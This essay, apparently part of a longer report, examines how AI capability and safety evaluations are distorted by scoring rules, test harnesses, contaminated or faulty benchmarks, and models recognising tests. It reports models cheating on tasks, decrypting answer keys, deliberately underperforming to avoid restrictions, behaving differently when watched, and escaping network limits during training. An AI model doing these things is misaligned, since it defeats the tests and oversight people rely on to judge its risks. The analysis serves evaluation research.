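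Later events are a reason for caution, because one model's clean result evidently did not guarantee the same for the next training run. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration flaw to get past network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

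Outsiders have begun to check the training itself. In November OpenAI gave four organizations access to some of its internal systems. One, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages.

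The next indicator at risk may be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on AI capability, based on perplexity and other tests. A developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit.

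OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer held to a perplexity limit could therefore put more effort into those techniques and build a more capable model with the same score. Banks do something similar when they move loans out of a regulated total. This distortion is plausible but cannot have happened yet, since the limits are only a proposal. The other tests might reveal it if they measure what a finished model can do.

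### Whether a warning spurs rivals

Competitors who hear a warning that a model has a dangerous ability also learn that the ability is within reach. They might then work faster, particularly in cybersecurity, where paying customers value the same skill. This fear is reasonable, but there seems to be no documented case of a developer speeding up because a rival announced a dangerous ability. Such a case would be difficult to establish because the leading companies were already racing to build more capable models and might have released the same ones on the same dates without the announcement.

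Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He does not name them, so the claim is plausible rather than observed. OpenAI reports that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is not evidence that one company's caution spread to another.

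Safety rules have spread more visibly. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic credits its own example, which fits the dates, but governments and researchers were also asking for such rules at the time. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

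OpenAI's framework already allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, and it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Its announcements about Astra do not invoke this clause. If OpenAI ever uses it, the same measured ability will lead to a weaker response than before because of another company's behaviour, rather than any change in the danger of OpenAI's model.

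## How evaluators and tested models can distort AI warning signals

Distortion can also arise earlier, while evaluators are measuring what a model can do. They have to decide what counts as a success, their tests become less accurate with use, and the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

### Three results from one set of runs

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not mean how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

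In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. Under its usual rule, which treats cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

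A hypothetical test shows how this happens. A model attempts ten tasks of each length, and the last three columns give its success rate under each rule.

| Human time per task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts | Cheating fails | Cheating left out | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
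| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the horizon, or the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, is about 6 hours, assuming the rate falls evenly with each doubling of task length. If the evaluator excludes attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 16 hours, but this figure rests on only four attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays above 50% even on the longest task, so the evaluator has to guess how much longer the horizon is.

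Each rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure ignores tasks the model could have solved honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating probably overstates the model's ability, because it presumably cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting cheating as success credits the model with the wrong skill, although finding hidden source code is a skill that matters in cybersecurity. If a developer had set an alarm at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered it under two of the three rules.

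METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was reasonable, but the trend is the least reliable guide when a model departs from it, which is when a warning would matter most.

### Two set-ups for the same puzzles

Evaluators also choose the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by solving them in few moves compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

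The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and keeps only the notes a model writes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 35.2% on the Standard one.

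OpenAI had drawn attention to this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies or tracking progress because the conditions are the same for everyone. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to what customers use, so it better indicates what the model could do after release. A warning system that used only the Standard score would have underestimated Astra.

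Comparing scores from the two harnesses can mislead readers. OpenAI gave 99.9% as Astra's score in its launch announcement, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise from 7.8%. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

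### Tests that wear out

For a time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability, and OpenAI used such tests to track progress under its safety framework. It consists of 500 problems that programmers had already solved in 12 public software projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests.

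By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit that found one fault that raises scores and another that lowers them.

Contamination raises scores because a model that has memorized an answer can pass without the skill the test is supposed to measure. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers can easily include them in training data, even by accident. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce a solution or the exact wording of a problem. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification code.

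Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests require a specifically named function that the description never mentions, so a correct solution without that function fails.

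The 59.4% figure applies only to problems OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. The slowdown in scores may therefore have come partly from the test.

The two faults do not cancel out, because a model that has seen the answer can meet the unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software. Suppose 16 of 100 problems have faulty tests. A model that solves 80% of the sound problems and has seen none of the answers scores about 67. A model that solves only 70% of the sound problems but has memorized the answers to 12 of the faulty ones scores about 71,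 so it ranks higher despite solving fewer of the sound problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests lax enough for incomplete solutions to pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the human reviewers considered only 482 sound. If the reviewers were right, those models must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

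Predictors of share returns also weaken after publication, but in that case investors' trading can remove the pattern itself. Contamination makes a model's score a less accurate measure of its programming ability without changing that ability much.

### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort even a new and well-made test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this awareness increased during an experimental stage of o3's training, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning identified such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had not included any alignment tests.

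In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research add that this kind of recognition stayed at zero on tests of ability. The increase is therefore more worrying for tests of whether a model misbehaves than for tests of whether it can write a cyberattack. The broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the work increased in both kinds of test.

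Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. The models' area under the ROC curve, the measure used earlier for crash indicators, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89; guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best at each of the three companies whose models they compared over time.

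This is probably an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering. Li and colleagues also had to assume that models answer honestly, and their public transcripts may not resemble a company's real traffic.

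Reading what the models write has the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separated test questions from ordinary chats. They found one in every model, but it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The pattern might partly reflect format, since the test questions looked little like the chats.

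Their results also depend on how they scored the answers. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. On a cautious scale from 0 to 3, it found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of answers from the fully trained Olmo models, one of the families studied. On a scale from 0 to 100, with different instructions, it found some sign in 57% to 67%. Anyone who quotes a rate of evaluation awareness therefore needs to give the scoring rule too, as with METR's time horizon.

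### Whether they behave differently

Recognising a test affects the result only if it changes how the model acts. The evidence that it does is mixed.

The clearest evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values biased their answers. When a sentence was added saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, bias fell in almost all the models. This shows how models behave when told about a test, but most gave little or no sign of noticing the test on their own.

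Experiments on models' own reasoning have produced conflicting results. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on open models' answers. They also cite a study in which such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests, and a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that such remarks reduced secret rule-breaking. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between when they were apparently observed and when they were not.

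The direction of the distortion can also vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some models refuse harmful requests when they recognise a safety test, while others comply because they think nothing real is at stake. In the second case, the test result overstates the danger.

A model may also use its knowledge of a test to raise its score. In a 1,266-problem test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, and it tried to do so 16 more times. Deliberate underperformance is more dangerous for a warning system because it could keep a model below a capability threshold. When Apollo Research and OpenAI let models find out that a high score would lead to restrictions, the released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% at an earlier stage of training.

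Test results could be misleading even if a model recognises only some tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 15% of real tasks for tests. It misbehaves only in tasks it classifies as real, and in 10% of those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, while the true rate in use would be 8.5%, about four times as high.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

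### What the remedies can fix

Keeping test sets private helps prevent contamination, and OpenAI now recommends that experts write new problems and leave them unpublished. This is expensive and makes mistakes in the tests harder to find. Engineers found the faults in both programming tests by reading the hidden tests and solutions, which outsiders cannot do if everything is private. Evaluators could keep a test secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards. Secrecy does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a new problem can still look like a test.

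Tests that resemble real use are harder to recognise. OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. But when Li and colleagues tried this, models judged conversations from Claude to be more like real use than those from other companies' models, and replacing several messages did not remove the difference.

Stating the scoring rule in advance limits an evaluator's freedom to pick a convenient result. METR already had a rule for cheating, which determined which figure was standard but could not make that figure reliable. A better rule would also define when a measurement is void and what happens next. For example, a developer could agree to add the safeguards if two reasonable ways of scoring fall on opposite sides of a threshold, though this would produce more false alarms. A rule set in advance would also have helped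 the sealed bubble forecasts, whose makers chose their measures of success during the experiment.

Evaluators embedded in a company can check things that outside tests can't reveal. METR said it would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that testing a finished model before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. With enough access, evaluators could compare versions of a model from different stages of training and read internal incident reports.

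Evaluators may have to give up some independence to get access to a model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. The evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November have a stronger right to publish unfavourable findings.

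Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tests because the tasks are real. OpenAI and Apollo Research found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with the programming tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a monitor has to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

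Monitoring also gives some warnings too late. It can reveal how a model behaves, but it reveals a dangerous ability only if somebody tries to use that ability. Monitoring works best as a check on earlier tests. If a model misbehaves much more often in use than it did in testing, evaluators should trust its other test results less.

### Where the comparison with markets holds

AI tests and financial indicators share some weaknesses. How dangerous booms look depends on how researchers define a boom or a crash, and how capable a model looks depends on how evaluators score cheating. Banks that know when supervisors will measure them can shrink their balance sheets for a few days, much as a model that recognises a test may behave better until it ends.

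The comparison is weaker when it comes to control. Traders are numerous and mostly independent. They copy one another, but none sets the price alone, and if some push it too far, others can profit by betting against them. An AI developer always controls the model and may also control the test and whether the result is published.

| Test | Who made the model | Who ran the test | Who published the result |
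|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR | METR, after OpenAI's review |
| ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | ARC Prize | ARC Prize and OpenAI |
| Test based on the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The last row describes the case furthest from a market. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorized target in 48% of these tests, but OpenAI has given the figure as 56% elsewhere. The two figures may count slightly different things, but outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out.

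AI testing has a large advantage over crash forecasting because evaluators can repeat an experiment. Nobody could rerun China's credit boom without the regulators' response, but evaluators can run the same model thousands of times, with and without telling it that it is being tested, and measure how much its behaviour changes. Before a model's release, however, the developer decides who may run that experiment.
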